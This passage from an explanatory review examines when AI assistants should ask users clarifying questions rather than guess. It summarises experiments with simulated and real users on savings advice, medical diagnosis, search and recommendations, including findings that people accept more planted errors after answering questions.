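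The user then asks where to put $20,000. Their years of frugal shopping suggest that they want low fees, which may well be right, and a fund that tracks the whole share market may have some of the lowest fees available. But those shopping habits are no evidence of when the user will need the money. If there is still a 30% chance that they need it soon, the fund loses $200 on average in the earlier example, however sure the assistant is that they are frugal.

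The habit is just as unhelpful when the user asks for a painkiller. Own-brand ibuprofen may be the cheapest option, and the user may be delighted with the price, but it is dangerous if they take warfarin. *PrefDisco* (2025), a benchmark for personalized reasoning, starts from the idea that only a small subset of a user's attributes matters for any task, so an assistant must first work out which ones. In the savings and medicine examples, the assistant correctly infers the user's preference about price, but the decision depends on something else.

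Records can contain relevant evidence too. If the user has recently paid a surveyor and a solicitor, the assistant might put the chance that they need the money soon at 95%. It should then favour the savings account, but asking would still be worth $50 on average, because one such user in twenty would be $1,000 better off in the fund. The assistant can also use the inference to ask a better question, namely whether the user is buying a house. An and colleagues suggest that assistants explain which evidence a suggestion is based on. If this assistant mentions the surveyor, a user who was only having a damp wall inspected can correct it.

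## Tests of asking policies on simulated users

When an assistant can't infer a preference reliably, it has to decide whether to ask. Researchers mostly test these decisions on simulated users, language models that answer from a hidden preference or fact, such as needing $20,000 for a house deposit in April. The assistant sees only the request. Because the researchers know the hidden answer, they can score the result:

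score = value of the final result − cost per question × number of questions

If a correct diagnosis earns 10 points and each question subtracts 0.05, an assistant that asks eight questions and gets the diagnosis right scores 9.6. The researchers choose both values, so the score measures how well a policy performs under a given penalty for taking up the user's attention, but not whether real users would set the penalty that low.

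### Asking more when more is at stake

Dong and colleagues tested their policy on four tasks, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first, the assistant asked yes-or-no questions to work out which of 100 animals the user had in mind. In the second, it diagnosed one of 15 diseases, starting from records of real conversations between doctors and patients. In the third, it saw five of a user's past flight choices and predicted which of three new flights they would prefer. In the fourth, it shopped online for a product after the researchers had removed details such as size or colour from the request.

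At each turn, the language model proposes a few questions and estimates how likely each animal, disease or preference is, both now and after each possible answer. The program then asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking, or makes its choice if no question is worth asking.

A correct diagnosis earned 10 points and a correct animal guess earned 1, so the new policy should ask for longer when another question could improve a diagnosis. In one medical case, it asked 13 questions and correctly diagnosed constipation. A policy that stopped at 90% confidence would have asked nine and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. In an animal game, the new policy correctly guessed an alpaca after eight questions, although it was only 55% confident, while the 90% policy would have asked 17.

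The averages are less tidy than these two examples.

| Model and task | Questions at a cost of 0.01 each | Questions at a cost of 0.05 each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, animals | 11.8 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4.1, diagnoses | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, animals | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, diagnoses | 7.6 | 7.0 |

GPT-4.1 asked more questions about animals than about diseases. That may be reasonable, because it takes nearly seven yes-or-no questions to pick out one of 100 equally likely animals and only about four to pick out one of 15 diseases. The models' responses to a higher penalty for asking are more informative. Gemini halved its questions about animals but asked almost as many about diseases as before, which is sensible when a diagnosis is worth ten times as much. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour on either task.

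The researchers also compared the policy with simpler rules, such as asking a fixed number of questions or stopping at a fixed level of confidence. They tried nine settings of these rules and picked the best one for each cost. The table shows Gemini's combined results on the animal and medical tasks. Judging by the detailed results, each score is the total from ten animal games and one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20.

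| Cost per question | Value-of-information policy | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (stop at 90% confidence) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (stop at 90% confidence) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (ask five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (stop at 50% confidence) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (ask nothing) |

The best rule changes with the cost, which is a good argument for a policy that needs no tuning. But the policy's lead at a cost of 0.05 may be much smaller than it looks, because a more detailed table in the same paper lists 4.05 for the policy and 3.79 for the best rival with the same model, tasks and cost.

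When each question carried a penalty of 0.20, the policy did worse on average than asking nothing. This should not happen if its estimates were accurate, because it would ask only when a question's expected benefit outweighed the penalty. The result suggests that the policy overestimated what its questions would achieve.

Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably calibrated for animals but less so for diagnoses. Such errors matter more when the stakes are high. If the assistant overestimates by five percentage points how much a question will improve its accuracy, it overvalues the question by 0.05 points in the animal game and by 0.5 points in a diagnosis. The second error is ten times the 0.05-point penalty for each question, so it could keep the assistant asking long after it should have stopped.

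The results on the other two tasks were mixed. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, the policy matched a fixed four-question rule on flights while asking an average of 1.5 questions. On shopping, it only tied with the 90% confidence rule. When the penalty was 0.05, asking no questions scored slightly higher than the policy (0.54 against 0.52, out of 1).

### Asking or waiting for a correction

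In Dong and colleagues' tests, the conversation ends when the assistant makes its choice. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested conversations in which the simulated user could object and the assistant could try again. Their system, REVOIR, keeps a weighted list of five things the user might mean and drafts five questions. For each question, it predicts how a user would reply under each meaning, revises the weights, drafts a new answer and estimates how good it would be. It then compares asking the best question with answering at once, allowing for a second attempt if the user can object.

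One test used ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a story filmed several times. The simulated user knew the intended meaning, and another language model graded the final answers from 0 to 1. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, answering immediately scored 0.49, and a version that had seen the correct answer scored 0.62. REVOIR scored 0.55 after an average of 5.6 questions, which closed about half the gap between those two scores.

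However, a plain prompt that told the same model to reason and then either ask or answer scored 0.54 after 3.8 questions. REVOIR also scored 0.54 when it asked about that many, so its extra calculation gained almost nothing. The calculation was more useful with GPT-5.4-mini, where REVOIR beat every version of the plain prompt. Policies that asked questions to reduce uncertainty came close to REVOIR, but they needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

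Developers can set GPT-5.4-mini to reason for longer before it replies. With the plain prompt, the model asked very few questions at any setting above low, and the extra reasoning did not consistently improve its answers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found similar trends in other models and think the models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to check whether information is missing. All the models they tested were fairly small, so the pattern may not hold for the strongest ones. Still, an assistant handling the savings request could plausibly spend an hour comparing share funds without finding out that the user needs the money in April.

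Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered several versions of the question at once instead of asking or guessing which one the user meant. When asked about Santa, it named actors from five versions of the story. With more reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than any method that asked questions, partly because the grading didn't penalize length.

An assistant could treat the $20,000 the same way, recommending a savings account if the user needs the money soon and a share fund if not. If the user only wants advice, this may well be better than asking, because the user gets something useful immediately. It doesn't work if the assistant has to move the money itself. And a warning that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin protects only users who read that far and know what they are taking.

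REVOIR asked fewer questions when the simulated user could correct it. With Llama 3.1 8B and the loosest limit on message length, it asked 2.6 questions instead of 5.6, received 1.3 corrections, and scored slightly higher. With the tightest limit, it asked one question instead of two, but corrections brought total interruptions to 2.2, slightly more than when the user couldn't correct it. With the plain prompt, the model asked more questions, 4.5 instead of 3.8, even though the chance of a correction made asking less necessary.

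### Learning preferences about breakfast

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a simulation in which a household assistant prepares breakfast for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of these preferences the assistant satisfies. The table gives results for users whose preferences did not appear in the assistant's training or examples.

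| Policy | Preferences satisfied | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28.6% | 0 |
| STaR-GATE (trained to ask) | 33.5% | 2.0 |
| Plain prompt | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO (trained to ask) | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| REVOIR without examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| Always ask | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR with examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Told all the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

The examples were other users' preference profiles, which showed REVOIR what people tend to care about at breakfast. When the examples also included the profile of the user it was serving, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences, against 44.1% for Reflection-DPO, which had trained on that user's profile. The 56.0% figure is a better guide to how REVOIR would do with a new user.

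REVOIR's success depended heavily on how it represented its beliefs. The version in the table estimates a separate probability for each possible preference, such as whether the user avoids dairy. Another version weighed six complete profiles, each combining several preferences. Without examples, that version satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, about the same as the plain prompt, even though it used the same rule for deciding when to ask. For the savings request, this result favours keeping separate estimates of when the user needs the money, how much risk they accept and whether they have other savings. If the assistant instead chose between "cautious retiree" and "ambitious young professional", neither profile would fit a cautious 25-year-old.

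The test is less informative about users' attention, because each question lowered the final score by only 0.05 percentage points, so even 22 questions would have lowered it by about one point. REVOIR stopped after two questions mainly because it estimated that further answers wouldn't improve breakfast. Even an assistant given every preference satisfied only 65.5% of them, so many of the failures came from planning and cooking, which no question could have fixed.

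### Telling ambiguity from ignorance

A model's answer can be uncertain because the user's meaning is unclear or because the model lacks the information needed to answer. A clarifying question helps only with the first problem. If a user asks "Who won the US Open?" and then clarifies that they mean the women's singles, a model with no information about the champion still can't answer.

Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, tested whether models could tell which requests would benefit from a clarifying question. They let a system clarify only 10%, 20% or 30% of requests and measured how much its results improved. The tasks were answering factual questions, translating sentences and judging whether one statement follows from another. Another model wrote the clarifying questions and answers in advance from the requests' known meanings, so a system's score depended on which requests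 it chose, not on how well it worded its questions.

INTENT-SIM generates a clarifying question, simulates ten replies from the user and groups the replies that mean the same thing. When the user's question was how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, 80% of the simulated users meant awards she had won and 20% meant nominations. The more evenly the replies are spread across meanings, the more useful it should be to ask.

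INTENT-SIM was the best of four methods in four of the six combinations of model and task, but none of the methods was very good. Given one request where clarification would improve the answer and one where it wouldn't, INTENT-SIM ranked them correctly 50% to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. In its best result, it achieved 49% of the possible improvement by clarifying 30% of the factual questions, while choosing questions at random would achieve about 30%. A simpler method, which measured how much the model's answers varied, did equally well in that case. The study used GPT-3 and LLaMA 2, so its scores are out of date. But any assistant that treats all uncertainty as a reason to ask will still ask unnecessary questions when it is uncertain because of gaps in its own knowledge.

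### Training models to ask

Calculating the value of each question takes a lot of computation. With Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR used about 11,000 to 22,000 tokens for each ambiguous question, compared with 2,600 for the plain prompt. Developers can instead train a model to ask good questions by having it practice with simulated users, though the result depends on what the training rewards.

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) gives a simulated user a background that the assistant can't see. A second model, which can see the background, writes an ideal response. Training then favours questions whose answers make the assistant more likely to produce that response. In the savings request, the answer "I need it in April" makes the assistant more likely to recommend a savings account, so training would favour asking about the date. The reward includes no penalty for taking up the user's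 attention.

People who rate responses for training usually see only the assistant's next message, so they may prefer a confident guess to a clarifying question, which helps only later in the conversation. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) simulate the user's reply to the question and the assistant's next answer, then judge the question by that answer.

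*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley et al., 2025) rewards a response for its effect on the rest of a simulated conversation. The reward combines the quality of the finished work, a rating of how well the assistant interacts with the user, and a penalty for length. The penalty accounts for the user's time, but not for how personal a question is.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that trained methods typically assume a question is always the same burden on the user. Such methods would ask a user in a hurry as many questions as a user with a free afternoon. REVOIR can adjust to a different burden without retraining, which is useful for an assistant that handles decisions about both $20 and $20,000.

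Training can also reward the wrong questions. In the household test, STaR-GATE satisfied fewer preferences than the plain prompt, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues attribute to too little useful feedback in training. They also adapted Reflection-DPO, which trains a model to ask for information that would help it match a better-informed model, to their ambiguous questions. The trained model asked two or three questions per request but scored only 0.45, below the 0.49 it could have scored by answering immediately. The researchers suspect that training favoured questions that made a terse reference answer more likely, while the test gave fuller answers higher scores. Because they had to rebuild a competing method for a task it wasn't designed for, this is weak evidence against training in general, but it does show that a model can learn to ask questions that make its answers worse.

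### Medical questions

With a simulated patient, researchers can withhold a symptom or a medicine from a model without putting anyone at risk. MediQ, a benchmark that Li, Balachandran and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives a model part of a patient's record and lets it ask a simulated patient for the rest before it answers a medical question. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompting models to ask questions did not consistently improve their performance on MediQ.

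Abbasian and colleagues instead used a separate program to choose the questions. It compares the patient's message with a database of medical relationships, lists the conditions that fit, and selects the questions that best distinguish between them. It then passes the answers to an ordinary language model. The researchers tested this on 1,034 artificial patient records, with about half of each patient's symptoms hidden at first.

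| Model | Correct diagnosis without questions | Correct diagnosis with questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.6% | 62.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 57.7% |

These gains probably exaggerate the value of asking. The models without questions did far worse than if they had always answered "viral sinusitis", which would have been right in 29% of cases. Those models had to match the name of the diagnosis exactly, and the program that asked the questions also narrowed down the possible diagnoses. When the researchers scored only the broad category of illness, accuracy rose from 75–84% without questions to 89–91% with them, a much smaller but still worthwhile improvement.

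In a second test, models judged whether a food was safe for a patient whose health condition the researchers had removed from the request. The models were right 81% to 90% of the time without asking questions, so the food alone must often have given them enough information. Asking questions raised every model's accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly approved 42 of the 186 unsafe foods when it answered directly and 6 when it had the patient's answers.

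With Gemini 3.1 Pro, asking questions raised accuracy slightly but made dangerous mistakes more common. The model approved 26 unsafe foods instead of 5 and forbade about 21 safe ones instead of 46. Asking therefore prevented about 25 unnecessary restrictions but added 21 dangerous approvals, which is an improvement only if approving an unsafe food is less than about 1.2 times as bad as forbidding a safe one. For someone with a serious allergy it is far worse, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the wrong policy for that user.

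*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of health conversations, instead grades a model's next response against criteria written by doctors. In the part on seeking context, the conversation leaves out something that a good answer may need, and the criteria can reward a response that asks for it. This tests whether a model identifies missing information that a doctor considers important. But the conversation ends with that response, so the test doesn't measure how well the model would use the patient's reply.

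### What simulated users leave out

These tests hardly account for boredom. Dong and colleagues subtract 0.05 points for every question, so twelve questions lose 0.6 points, which is still less than a correct animal guess earns. If each question were 10% more tiresome than the last and the penalty rose to match, the twelve would lose 1.07 points, more than the guess earns. Real users can also leave. If 5% of patients gave up at each question, about a third would be gone after eight questions without a diagnosis, even if the policy had looked excellent in simulation.

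Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem with a simulated user who brushed off a fifth of the assistant's questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still gave the best answers when the user couldn't correct it. But the simulated user brushed off questions at random, whereas one would expect someone who was losing patience to do so more often as the conversation went on.

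Misunderstandings and false answers are harder to simulate because the simulated user answers from a written description. A program that reads "takes warfarin" in a record will probably say yes when asked about anticoagulants. A patient may say no because they don't know warfarin is an anticoagulant, or because they have forgotten about the tablets. Some people also understate how much they drink or owe. A false answer can be worse than an ignored question because it can make the assistant confident of something untrue. None of the tests by Dong and colleagues, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues or Abbasian and colleagues measured how well their policies work when users sincerely believe a wrong answer.

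Simulated users are also too good at spotting mistakes, because they can compare the assistant's answer with what they were told to want. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked this by asking nine people to read recorded conversations and say whether the final answer would have satisfied them. The people agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected. Some of those rejections were too strict, but in six cases people accepted an answer that conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant.

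REVOIR asks fewer questions when it predicts that the user will correct its mistakes, so simulation overstates its performance when real users overlook mistakes. The people in this check had the intended meaning written out for them, but someone asking where to put their savings would have less to check the answer against and may overlook more mistakes.

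## Experiments with people on everyday tasks

Experiments with people can show how often users lose patience or give wrong answers. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) had people look for a particular product using a system that asked them questions about it. Participants answered 11 to 21 questions on average. Most continued until they reached the product, but some stopped because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant. Between 66% and 84% found the system helpful.

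However, 12% to 17% of the answers contradicted the description of the product the participant was looking for. If savers were wrong that often about when they needed their money, asking them in the earlier savings example would be worth about $430 to $510 instead of $700. That is still far more than asking costs, but an assistant shouldn't treat one answer as certain.

The participants had come to find a product, so the questions didn't interrupt other work. If an assistant asks about someone's savings while they are writing a report, they have to answer and then find their place again. For an assistant that works in the background, this recovery could be a large part of the attention its questions require, and an experiment like this one doesn't measure it.

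### Good and poor questions

The effect of a question also depends on how good it is. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people do web searches, some with clarifying questions and some without. In one task, participants were planning a holiday in Bellevue, Washington. A good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", with the city in Washington among the answers. A middling question was whether they wanted information about Bellevue in Nebraska. A poor one was what they would like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York.

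Each question appeared at the top of the results page with up to five answers to click. The design copied Bing's clarifying questions. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) examined 74.6 million instances of Bing showing such questions. The table compares searches with no questions, with a question every time, and with questions that were all of the same quality.

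| Questions shown | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Search time | Relevant results saved | Relevant results per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 67 seconds | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Every time, including good ones | 3.32 | 109 seconds | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Only poor ones | 3.00 | 69 seconds | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Only middling ones | 3.63 | 56 seconds | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Only good ones | 3.65 | 90 seconds | 3.0 | 2.0 |

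Showing only good questions worked best, while asking every time slowed people down without making them more satisfied. But outcomes varied widely from person to person, and the first row did not differ from the others by a statistically significant amount in time or results saved, so the third row is not good evidence that poor questions make people more efficient.

In *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023) also found that good questions improved both performance and satisfaction. They concluded that poor and middling questions did harm, and that people might do better with no questions at all. But in the 89-person study, people who saw middling questions were about as satisfied as those who saw good ones. The evidence against irrelevant questions is therefore stronger than the evidence against middling ones.

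The 89-person study also tested whether a good question could make up for an earlier poor one. After a poor first question, people clicked on 61% of good questions but only 12% of further poor ones, so they were still willing to answer. But their satisfaction was only slightly higher when a good question followed the poor one (3.04) than when another poor one did (2.97). Sessions with a good question followed by a poor one scored 3.28. This gives an assistant some reason to ask its best question first, even if it plans to ask several.

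These experiments probably understate how annoying a poor question from an assistant would be. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) points out that someone using a search engine can skip the question and go straight to the results. In the 89-person study, people clicked on about a quarter of the poor questions and nearly two-thirds of the others. Users can't skip a question if the assistant withholds its answer until they reply. Developers could make poor questions less annoying by having the assistant give a provisional answer alongside them, at least when acting on that answer wouldn't be dangerous.

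### When people choose to ask

In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people ask more questions when they are less sure what someone wants and when a mistake would be worse.

In one experiment, 125 people chose replies in scenarios such as a customer asking a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" The bartender could ask what the customer was in the mood for, list every drink, list only the cocktails, or list only the soft drinks. The menu had four or eight drinks. Participants knew either that customers liked both kinds of drink equally or that they almost certainly preferred one kind.

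With the long menu, people asked more often when they were unsure what the customer wanted. With the short menu, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, and they tended to list everything instead. The researchers explain this with *expected regret*, the amount someone can expect to lose by acting now rather than with full information. It equals the value of a question that always gets a true answer.

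Their model gives a perfectly suited reply a value of 1 and a reply about the wrong kind of drink a value of 0. It estimates from participants' choices that listing everything loses 0.11 with the short menu and 0.32 with the long one. It also estimates a 17% chance that a guess is wrong when the customer's taste is fairly predictable and a 49% chance when it isn't. The table shows the expected regret of the best reply the bartender can give without asking.

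| Customer's taste | Short menu | Long menu |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly predictable | 0.11 (list everything) | 0.17 (guess) |
| Unpredictable | 0.11 (list everything) | 0.32 (list everything) |

When the menu is short, the bartender gains little by asking a question, even when very unsure what the customer wants, because listing all four drinks suits everyone and takes little effort. An assistant likewise gains little by asking about the savings request, because it can easily give a separate recommendation for each of the two cases. If there were eight relevant cases, that answer would be tedious and asking would be more useful.

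In the other experiment, 120 people rated how likely they were to respond in various ways to an instruction, such as one from a friend to get a pot from the kitchen cabinet. The kitchen had one, two or three cabinets. The possible mistakes ranged from opening the wrong cabinet to breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

Having two possibilities instead of one raised people's rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100. Having three instead of two made no difference, although the chance of a wrong guess would rise from a half to two-thirds if the possibilities were equally likely. People also asked more when mistakes were more serious, but the estimated effect was only about 4 points.

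The researchers had expected uncertainty to matter most when mistakes were serious. In the experiment with drinks, it did matter more when the alternative was a long list, but a long list is only a mild inconvenience. In the experiment with instructions, uncertainty raised the rating for asking by 21 points when mistakes were serious and by 19 when they were trivial, a difference too small to show much.

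An assistant probably shouldn't copy this behaviour, because it would then ask about $20 almost as readily as about $20,000. Participants were only imagining the sledgehammer and might have been more careful with a real one. The researchers also didn't vary how burdensome it was to ask. They note that people may avoid asking a superior a question because it makes them look incompetent, which is a poor reason for an assistant to guess.

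### Training an assistant to ask better questions

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* describes a way to train assistants to ask better questions without collecting conversations with people. The researchers started with detailed descriptions of photographs. A language model split each description into separate details, hid between 1 and 15 of them, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for a picture.

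The assistant, based on the small model Qwen3-8B, then questioned a simulated user that had the full description but revealed only what the assistant asked about. At the end, the assistant wrote its own description of the picture. Another model checked this description for each hidden detail with questions such as "Is the car red?", and the assistant's reward was the share of hidden details it had recovered.

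With one question allowed for each hidden detail, the trained assistant recovered 78% of the details and the untrained one 28%. Without any questions, both recovered about 14%, so the training had improved the assistant's questions but not its guesses. But trained assistants that chose how many questions to ask generally asked too few, and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details than when they had to ask one per detail.

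The researchers then tested the trained and untrained assistants with 76 people, who each completed six rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching picture, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. The program then generated the picture.

| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
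| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained assistant produced closer matches with fewer questions and in less time. Its advantage was clear when people answered three to five questions, but not when they answered none or one. This is what one would expect if the advantage came from the questions.

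However, people did more reading and writing with the trained assistant. Each question and its answer totaled about 95 words, compared with about 40 with the untrained assistant. The training may have encouraged this, because the number of questions was fixed and the reward included no penalty for long questions. The trained assistant also asked fewer yes-or-no questions, and open questions usually take more thought to answer.

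It is therefore unclear whether the trained assistant was less work for its users. The researchers suggest that people stopped sooner because they felt they had said enough, but some may have stopped because the questions were long. The study didn't measure mental effort, and the researchers don't claim to have reduced it. The time saved may also overstate the benefit. The trained assistant generated less than half as much text as the untrained one, mostly because it reasoned less before each question, so people may just have spent less time waiting.

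The gain in similarity is also hard to interpret. Another AI model compared the pictures on a scale where 1 means identical, and the researchers didn't ask participants whether they preferred the results. It's unclear whether an improvement of 0.016 would be obvious to someone looking at the two pictures.

The experiment tested which questions to ask but not whether to ask, because both assistants asked a question at every turn and the participants decided when to stop. They could judge this well because they had the photograph in front of them and could see what was missing from their request. But a saver who doesn't realize that the date matters might stop after two questions about risk, believing the assistant knows enough.

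### Accepting more mistakes after answering questions

In their experiment with planted mistakes, Zheng and colleagues studied what people do after answering questions about their preferences. Half of the 180 participants answered two such questions before each recommendation. All participants then either accepted the recommendation unchanged or marked the parts they wanted changed and wrote what they would ask the assistant to do.

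One participant might be choosing an apartment in Chicago and say at the start that the deposit can't exceed one month's rent. The assistant asks whether they would rather move in soon or wait and save on moving costs, and they choose to move in soon. A faulty recommendation would be an apartment that is available in three days but requires a deposit of two months' rent. It meets the preference they just gave but breaks their original requirement.

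| Result | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Time spent reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Answering the assistant's questions made people more satisfied and more likely to accept its mistakes. They also felt that it understood them better and that they had less need to double-check its work, but they didn't report trusting it more. A developer who measured only trust and satisfaction would therefore not notice that people were accepting more mistakes.

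People who had answered questions accepted more flawed recommendations than people who hadn't, mainly when the mistake was in a part of the decision that the questions had covered. They accepted 60% of those recommendations, but only 43% when the mistake was elsewhere, which is close to the 39% for people who answered no questions. Similarly, a saver who has just answered a question about risk might not notice that the recommended fund is unsuitable for money they need in April, even if they mentioned April in their first message.

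People told good recommendations from bad ones about as well with the questions as without them. They accepted correct recommendations 22 percentage points more often than faulty ones without questions, and 24 points more often with them. But with questions, they were more likely to accept both kinds. That saves time when most recommendations are correct, but it is dangerous when a single mistake could cost someone their house deposit.

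The experiment couldn't show whether asking reduces mistakes, because the researchers planted the same number in both groups. If the acceptance rates in the table held elsewhere, questions would have to prevent a quarter of an assistant's mistakes to keep people from accepting more faulty recommendations than they would without questions (39 ÷ 52 = 0.75). A question that reveals the April date could easily be worth this risk, but one about whether the user prefers a fund with a mobile app probably isn't.

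Dropping the questions wouldn't solve the problem either. Participants who answered no questions still accepted 39% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, and they identified the mistake in their written requests for only 38%. They had been instructed to check the recommendations against the requirements, which were on the screen throughout. Most people in the study said they always or often checked details when using AI.

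Zheng and colleagues also ran a pilot with 21 people, who each saw one recommendation that broke a requirement and another that misreported a fact from its source. Six people found the broken requirement, and only one found the false fact. These results suggest that users can miss most of an assistant's mistakes, which weakens the case for having the assistant act first and rely on users to correct it.

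Vague doubts did little to help participants fix mistakes. At the end of the study, the researchers explained each mistake and asked participants whether they had noticed it. People who said they had noticed the specific mistake had left that part of the recommendation unchanged 24% of the time, compared with 90% for those who had only suspected that something was wrong. The rate was almost the same for those who had noticed nothing. Participants answered after hearing the explanation, so hindsight may have affected their answers, but the results still suggest that users need to know what is wrong before they will object.

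### Better-fitting answers as a rival explanation

People may have accepted more recommendations after answering questions because those recommendations suited them better. Two of the three parts followed the participant's stated preferences. When there were no questions, a program chose between the options at random, which gave people more reason to ask for changes unrelated to the planted mistakes.

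This explains some of the difference. The share of recommendations that prompted a request based on personal preference fell from 19% without questions to 11% with them. The share that prompted any request fell from 54% to 40%, so preference-based requests account for at most 8 of those 14 percentage points. The rest must have come from fewer requests for other changes, such as corrections or further information.

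A better fit could also discourage people from checking. Someone who sees that the apartment is available this week, as they wanted, may skim the sentence about the deposit. This would explain why people overlooked mistakes mainly in the parts the questions had covered. Zheng and colleagues favor the explanation that answering a question also makes that part of the decision feel settled. They acknowledge that their data can't separate the two effects, and that people may have read faster because the questions had made the options familiar.

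To separate the effect of asking questions from the effect of recommendations that fit, researchers could collect everyone's preferences a week earlier and give everyone recommendations that fit them, but have the assistant ask questions in only one group. If that group still accepted more mistakes than the other, asking would be the cause. If not, an assistant that inferred preferences correctly without asking would create the same danger.

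The evidence that people noticed fewer mistakes after answering questions is weaker than the evidence that they accepted more. Participants who answered questions identified the planted mistake in 30% of faulty recommendations, compared with 38% for those who didn't. They later reported noticing 40% of the mistakes, compared with 50%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so both could be due to chance, though a larger study might well find a real effect. Participants who answered questions identified 23% of the mistakes in parts the questions had covered and 37% of those elsewhere, a statistically significant difference.

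### Helping people catch mistakes

Repeating the user's requirements at the top of an answer may do little to help users catch mistakes. Zheng and colleagues' participants already had the list beside the recommendation and still missed most of the mistakes. It might be more useful to put each requirement next to the part of the recommendation it affects, as in "Deposit: two months' rent. Your limit: one month." The user could then see the conflict without searching for it.

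Zheng and colleagues propose that assistants show which parts of an answer they personalized, which requirements they checked, and what they assumed. An assistant recommending a share fund could write, "I've assumed you won't need this money for at least ten years." That takes a few seconds to read, and someone buying a house in April would have a good chance of noticing that the assumption is wrong. A general label such as "timing: covered" could be worse than no label, because it suggests that there is nothing left to check. The researchers didn't test this proposal.

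They also suggest asking the user to compare the recommendation with their requirements before accepting it. Zheng and colleagues review earlier experiments in which similar methods worked in other settings. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that making people stop and think reduced over-reliance on AI advice, although people liked these methods less. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry and colleagues, 2023) found that questions designed to make people reason helped them spot flawed claims. Nobody has shown that either method works on people who have just answered questions about their preferences and feel that the matter is settled.

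More explanation isn't a reliable substitute. The same review describes experiments in which explanations made people more willing to accept AI advice whether it was right or wrong, while links to sources helped them reject wrong answers. Links wouldn't have exposed the mistakes in Zheng and colleagues' main experiment, because every recommendation reported its sources accurately. The listing did specify two months' rent, but the participant had set a limit of one.

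The assistant can also check its own answer before showing it, and Zheng and colleagues recommend extra checks on the parts it has asked about, where users may be least careful. They didn't test this either, but it takes up none of the user's attention. Comparing a deposit of two months' rent with a limit of one month should be easy for a current model. But the assistant can check only against requirements it knows about, so this wouldn't protect a saver who never mentioned April.

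## Experiments with people on health and financial advice

In Zheng and colleagues' experiment on everyday decisions, participants could see a list of their requirements throughout. Someone with a bad headache doesn't have a list like that and may not realize that a stiff neck is worth mentioning. Experiments on health and financial advice can show how much users leave out, and whether they decide better when an assistant asks for the missing information.

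### What users leave out

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to act out medical scenarios as though they had fallen ill at home. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five responses, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

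| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People without an AI model chose the right response about as often as those with one, and were better at naming a relevant condition.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations. Of the gap of about 60 percentage points in the first column, roughly 26 points therefore arose because the model never mentioned a relevant condition. The other 34 or so arose because users' final answers omitted a relevant condition that the model had mentioned.

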